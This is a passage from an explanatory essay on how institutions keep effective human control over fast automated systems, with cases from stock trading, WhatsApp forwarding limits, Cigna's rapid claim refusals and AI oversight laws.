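They recommend the medium-risk measures wherever possible, and bans or removals only when necessary. But limiting the spread of harmful posts also depends on detection, which they rate as high-risk. Limiting a post's spread does less damage than removing it if the detection was wrong, but it doesn't make such mistakes rarer. Platforms can avoid accusing anyone by slowing every message equally, for example with a limit on forwarding.

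The ratings are early judgements by a small group, but they reflect a real difficulty in comparing the diffuse harm propaganda does to society with the harm a wrongful ban does to one identifiable person. Defenders who count only the harm they can see will do too little, and those who assume the worst about propaganda can justify almost any ban. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that doing nothing could be less ethical than acting and managing the risks. That argument would be stronger with better evidence of how much harm influence operations do.

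Their condition is *meaningful human control*, which requires more than having a person approve each decision, since a moderator may accept the software's advice by reflex. They suggest that the software's explanations should encourage moderators to question its advice, and that people should sometimes investigate cases in depth themselves. Someone must also be answerable for mistakes, such as silencing a whistleblower.

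They want whoever controls the defences to be trusted by the people being protected, and suggest elected governments, users or leaders of online communities. Elected governments are an awkward choice because, as Schroeder and colleagues point out, domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information. A governing party that controlled the defences during an election would decide which of its rivals' supporters to treat as fake.

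## Can people keep effective control over faster systems?

Van Diggelen and colleagues want a person in charge of automated defences against propaganda, but a moderator with thousands of cases a day has little real control over any one case. Institutions have other ways to keep a fast contest manageable, most of which don't require anyone to review each decision.

| Tool | How it works | Main cost | Can one side adopt it alone? |
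|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing the exchange | Handles everything that arrives in a short interval together | A small delay for everyone | No, the marketplace has to do it |
| Pausing | Stops all activity at a set limit | Blocks sensible trades too | A market can, but linked markets need matching rules |
| Capping or charging for volume | Limits how much each participant sends | Blocks or taxes useful messages | Yes for its own output, but rivals can still send more |
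| Human approval | A person checks each decision | Staff time | Yes, but a rival may be faster or cheaper |
| Liability and records | Makes somebody pay for harm and preserves the evidence | Paperwork and slow lawsuits | It can keep records, but only the law can impose liability |

### Trading in batches

The plan by Budish and colleagues to process orders in batches would work like this:

1. The exchange divides the day into short intervals, such as a tenth of a second.
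2. During an interval, traders send, change or cancel orders without seeing each other's new ones. Nothing trades yet.
3. When the interval ends, the exchange adds up how many shares people want to buy and sell at each price, and finds the price at which the two amounts match.
4. Buyers who bid more than that price and sellers who asked for less all trade at that one price.
5. Orders that didn't trade stay for the next interval unless their owners cancel them.

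In the earlier example, a firm offers shares at £10.00 just as news raises their value to £10.05. If it offers 1,000 shares under the usual rules, the fastest rival buys them all and makes £50. In a batch, several rivals see the news before the interval ends, and the exchange ignores who bid first. If three rivals bid £10.03, £10.04 and £10.05 for all 1,000 shares, the highest bidder gets them at a price between £10.04 and £10.05. The slow firm then loses at most £10 instead of £50, and it would probably have had time to cancel its offer.

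Speed still helps when news arrives just before an interval ends. But the average winner in the London data was only 79 millionths of a second ahead. With intervals of a tenth of a second, that lead would matter in about one race in 1,300, so firms would have little reason to pay for faster connections such as undersea cables.

Batching makes ordinary investors wait a twentieth of a second on average. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim predict that it should also leave more offers waiting in the market, which would make small flash crashes less likely. Their prediction fits the evidence that a typical price spike happens when a large order meets few offers.

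Batching removes a reason to compete on speed, but it doesn't give people time to intervene, since nobody can react within a tenth of a second. A trader can't introduce it alone, though an exchange could. The exchange would lose income from selling fast data, and prices on other exchanges would keep moving during its intervals.

A similar rule that let shops change prices only at midnight might help shoppers. In Brown and MacKay's model, prices are lower when both shops set them at the same moment than when one can respond to the other, so the rule would lower prices there. But real shops would then be slower to react to a shortage.

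### The trading halts of 24 August 2015

After the 2010 flash crash, American regulators introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes the rules. The system compares the best price on offer with the average price over roughly the last five minutes. For large companies, trading stops if the price reaches a limit 5 percent away from that average and stays there for more than 15 seconds. For most smaller companies, the limit is 10 percent. Both limits double for the first 15 minutes of the trading day. A pause lasts at least five minutes and applies to every exchange, so traders can't trade the share on another one.

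The system faced a severe test on 24 August 2015, when American share prices opened sharply lower amid fears about China's economy. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts. Most involved exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of investments but trade like a single share. Markets Media reports an estimate, cited by an SEC commissioner, of more than 1,000 fund halts, about 85 percent of the day's total. Gerig and Murphy found that 302 of 1,569 funds paused. Together, these figures imply that the average paused fund stopped more than three times.

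A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, nearly half of the investments held by the funds did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, so traders had trouble judging what the funds were worth. Trading pauses also stopped bargain hunters from buying funds that had fallen too far. But late openings in New York can't fully explain the price swings, because a fund that tracks companies listed on Nasdaq also swung sharply.

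The pauses mostly affected funds under real pressure. Gerig and Murphy found that the quarter of funds with the biggest jump in trading were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. Funds that had lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as those that had lost the fewest.

It isn't clear how much further prices would have fallen that morning without the pauses. The repeated halts show that five minutes was often too short for a fund's price to settle. Compliance Week (2016) reports that exchanges made the problems worse because their halts and responses were inconsistent, and that they later worked on common rules. A circuit breaker for one market can therefore cause trouble in another if traders need both prices.

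A five-minute trading pause gives people time to think, unlike the five-second halt in Chicago in 2010. But it also prevents investors from selling when they urgently need to, and traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts.

### Knight Capital's missing limit

A company can also put a circuit breaker on its own software. Knight Capital, which handled about 10 percent of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because it lacked one. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong:

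1. In late July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked.
2. The new code reused an old on-off setting. On the missed server, this setting still started a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003.
3. The old program needed a counter to tell it when it had filled a customer's order. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without testing the program again.
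4. On the morning of 1 August, the program began sending orders and didn't stop.
5. Trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which started the old program there too.

Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in 37 companies' shares whose prices moved by over 10 percent.

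Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the disabled program, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up at the opening, but their monitoring screen didn't show the firm's limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Under a *pre-trade limit*, software checks each order before it leaves the firm and blocks any that would take the firm past a set amount, so nobody has to be watching. The account where the shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. If the $6.65 billion built up at a steady pace, it passed $2 million in less than a second. If Knight had lost the same proportion of $2 million, the loss would have been about $140,000.

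Such a limit will occasionally block a legitimate trade. But any firm can adopt one alone, and most of the benefit goes to that firm. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, so its failure looks more like neglect than the result of competitive pressure to abandon a safeguard.

### Limiting how far a message travels

Volume limits can also slow rumours. WhatsApp reduced the number of chats to which people could forward a message at once from 20 to five. In April 2020 it lowered the limit to one for messages that people had already forwarded many times. WhatsApp (2020) reported that its earlier limits had cut forwarding by 25 percent worldwide. Two weeks after the stricter rule, the company said the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70 percent, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying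 limits* (2020).

These figures come from the company and count messages, so they don't measure how many people hold false beliefs. Gadgets 360 points out that people can get round the limit by copying the text and pasting it into each chat, so pasted messages may have replaced some of the missing forwards.

The equation for feedback loops shows why a limit may stop one rumour and not another. Suppose everyone who forwards a message sends it to as many chats as the limit allows, and each chat has 50 new readers. The coefficient k is then the number of new forwarders that each forwarder creates:

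| Limit | 1% of readers forward it | 4% of readers forward it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 chats | 10 | 40 |
| 5 chats | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1 chat | 0.5 | 2 |

With a limit of one chat, the duller message dies out because k is below 1, but the more exciting one keeps spreading.

In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) used data from 6,470 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, collected around elections, to simulate how a message would spread between groups that shared members. Limiting forwards to five chats slowed the spread by a factor of ten or more, but highly viral content still reached the whole network. The data come from public groups, so the results may not apply to private chats.

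A delay can still help. About 80 percent of the images in the data lasted no more than two days, so people may lose interest in a slow rumour before it gets far. Fact-checkers also have more time to respond. Melo and colleagues suggest that WhatsApp go further by temporarily restricting forwarding for suspicious content and users, especially during elections, but somebody would have to judge what is suspicious. The ordinary limit avoids that judgment because it applies to every message, so it also slows useful ones, such as health advice.

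WhatsApp could impose the limit on all its users because it owns the service. An honest campaign that limited only its own messages would only reduce its own reach.

Limits on the number of submissions might also reduce paperwork. In the $1,000 dispute, a cap of five letters a side would leave each side with an expected gain of $475, because each would spend only $25. The $45 charge per letter also reduces the number to five, but it leaves each side with $250 because $225 from each goes to the arbitrator. A cap is therefore better for a customer with little money, but it works only if the arbitrator knows who is sending the letters. A cap of one comment per person would not have stopped the student who sent 7.7 million comments under invented names.

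### Approval in 1.2 seconds

Requiring a person to approve a system's decisions can become a formality. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated PxDx, a system used by the large American health insurer Cigna. It checked each test or treatment against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna would pay for it, and sent claims that didn't match to a company doctor for refusal. Former employees said the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One described signing 50 in ten seconds.

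Internal documents showed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work in total. At six minutes each, the same cases would have kept about 90 doctors busy full-time.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it disputed the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them. It also said nobody lost care, because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients could still receive a bill, as one man did for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the man had no previous record of a deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test, and Cigna eventually paid.

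The problem depends on the cost of human review rather than on clever software, since Cigna's list was simple compared with today's AI. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and a doctor review the claim, costs a few hundred dollars. Reviewing each claim properly would therefore have cost more than refusing it saved, and Cigna would probably have kept paying for the test. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, argued that everyone benefits when insurers stop paying for unnecessary care. But Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal, so few of its mistakes would have been discovered.

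### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer who spends six minutes on each case handles 80 in an eight-hour day. If automation increases the number of cases tenfold, the organisation needs ten reviewers to spend the same time on each. If it keeps one, that person has 36 seconds per case. A reviewer still signs every decision, so an outsider who sees only the signatures cannot tell how long each review took.

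More time would not solve everything, because people also have *automation bias*, a tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when there is evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists dropped from 82 percent to 46 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

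Pressure from managers can add to this bias. Mello and colleagues report concerns that insurers push reviewers to follow AI recommendations to save money. They also warn that an AI summary of a patient's file may give the reviewer a fixed idea of the right answer before the review begins.

### When AI can help the reviewer

AI helps most when it reduces the number of cases a person has to decide. Suppose an insurer receives 800 requests a day and software approves the 640 that clearly meet the insurer's rules. Two reviewers can then spend six minutes on each of the other 160. Automating approvals is safer for patients than automating refusals, because the insurer has good reason to look for mistaken approvals, which cost it money, while a patient may never challenge a mistaken refusal.

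For the harder cases, an insurer could have the doctor record a decision before seeing the AI's advice. The advice would then serve as a second opinion, which could be compared with the doctor's decision when they disagree. This takes longer than reading a summary, but it avoids most automation bias.

Somebody still has to check the AI. A second AI could do it cheaply, but it might have the same faults if both use the same underlying model. Regular checks of randomly chosen cases are a better safeguard. If software gets 2 percent of its decisions wrong, checking 150 random cases gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. One person could review them in less than two days. These checks won't prevent harm to every patient, but they can reveal that a system needs fixing.

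Managers can also test reviewers by slipping in cases with known errors and counting how many they catch. These tests matter for the software too. Mello and colleagues warn that some tools learn from which suggestions people accept, so a reviewer who accepts mistakes may train the software to repeat them.

### Liability and records

Liability raises b, the share of the harm that a company bears, in the earlier inequality bH > w + d. It doesn't require regulators to decide how fast the software may run or how many people should watch it. But the injured party needs evidence, and the company usually has most of it.

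The lawsuit against Cigna over PxDx shows how long a legal challenge can take. Patients sued in 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge let part of the case continue, partly because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that three of the six plaintiffs lacked the right to sue on some counts.

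By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp 2026.08.24 JOINT STIPULATION* (2026). The case's status is unclear, because Georgetown Law also lists an order of dismissal from 13 August. Either way, three years is a long time for a patient to wait over a bill of a few hundred dollars. Often the only practical way to bring such small claims is a class action, which combines many of them.

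Records can also become a formality. The SEC had adopted a rule in November 2010 that required firms like Knight to limit their orders automatically, describe their controls in writing and have the chief executive certify each year that they complied. Knight's description left out important systems. Its chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, without noticing that the statement didn't certify the controls themselves. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when it accidentally traded using test data. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether another system could fail in a similar way.

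Liability works poorly when a company doesn't see the danger. Knight bore the $460 million loss itself, but the risk of such a loss had not led the firm to connect its limits. In such cases, a specific rule and an inspector who tests whether the block works may do more than the threat of a larger fine.

### Laws on human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems, including those that screen job applicants or set prices for health insurance. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, overrule it and stop it. Companies must also make these people aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Share trading and ordinary shop prices are not on the law's list of high-risk uses.

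These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay would give companies longer to prepare, but in the meantime more of them may build their work around systems not designed for oversight.

Several American states have passed laws on how health insurers refuse care. In California, since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional can refuse care as medically unnecessary. A 2025 Texas law forbids insurers' reviewers to use an automated system to make such refusals, even partly. In Arizona, since July 2026, a medical director must review each refusal personally and cannot rely solely on another person's recommendation. None of these laws sets a minimum time for a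 review, so a regulator judging a review would need records of how long the doctor spent and which files they opened. State insurance laws also generally don't cover health plans in which employers pay workers' medical bills themselves, because federal law governs those plans.

Mello and colleagues want insurers to formally attest that they use AI only for simple approvals, and regulators to make insurers disclose which tools they used, how they used them and with what results. This would help outsiders spot nominal approval, provided somebody audits the statements. Audits are needed because a signed statement can mean little, as Knight's certificate shows.

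In *The Politics of Speed*, an April 2026 article for the United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala calls for "deliberate friction" in military and diplomatic AI. Marwala would limit how quickly a model can update itself without human oversight, require weapons and sensors to keep records that investigators can audit, and put a person between a warning and any escalation. The article gives the example of an AI that predicts a 70 percent chance of attack and triggers a defensive move. The other side's AI interprets this move as preparation for war and responds, which seems to confirm the first prediction. A delay would give someone time to ask what the other side was doing before the first alarm.

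### Why shared limits need enforcement

Each participant can still gain by breaking a limit that helps everyone. Suppose both sides of the $1,000 dispute agree to send only five letters each, which gives each an expected gain of $475. If one side secretly sends 27 while the other keeps its promise, the cheating side's chance of winning rises to 84 percent and its expected gain to about $709. Because cheating adds $234, the honest side has good reason to expect it and to cheat as well.

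Cheating, like a seller's lies, becomes unprofitable once the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain. The penalty has to exceed $468 if the arbitrator catches half of all cheats, and $2,340 if it catches one in ten. The second figure is more than twice the sum in dispute, so better detection is often more practical than harsher punishment.

Enforcement is easiest where everything passes through one place. An exchange that runs batch auctions doesn't need traders to promise not to race, because its software ignores who came first. WhatsApp's limit works the same way for anyone who uses the forward button. An insurer's promise to review cases properly is harder to enforce because the review happens inside the company.

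Limits on speed are hardest to enforce between states. Under Marwala's proposal, one country would have to verify that another had not secretly shortened its delays or let its models update faster. Neither would willingly let the other inspect its military software, and no arbitrator could fine a country that cheated. A country that suspected its rival of cheating might remove its own delays during a crisis, when they would be most useful.
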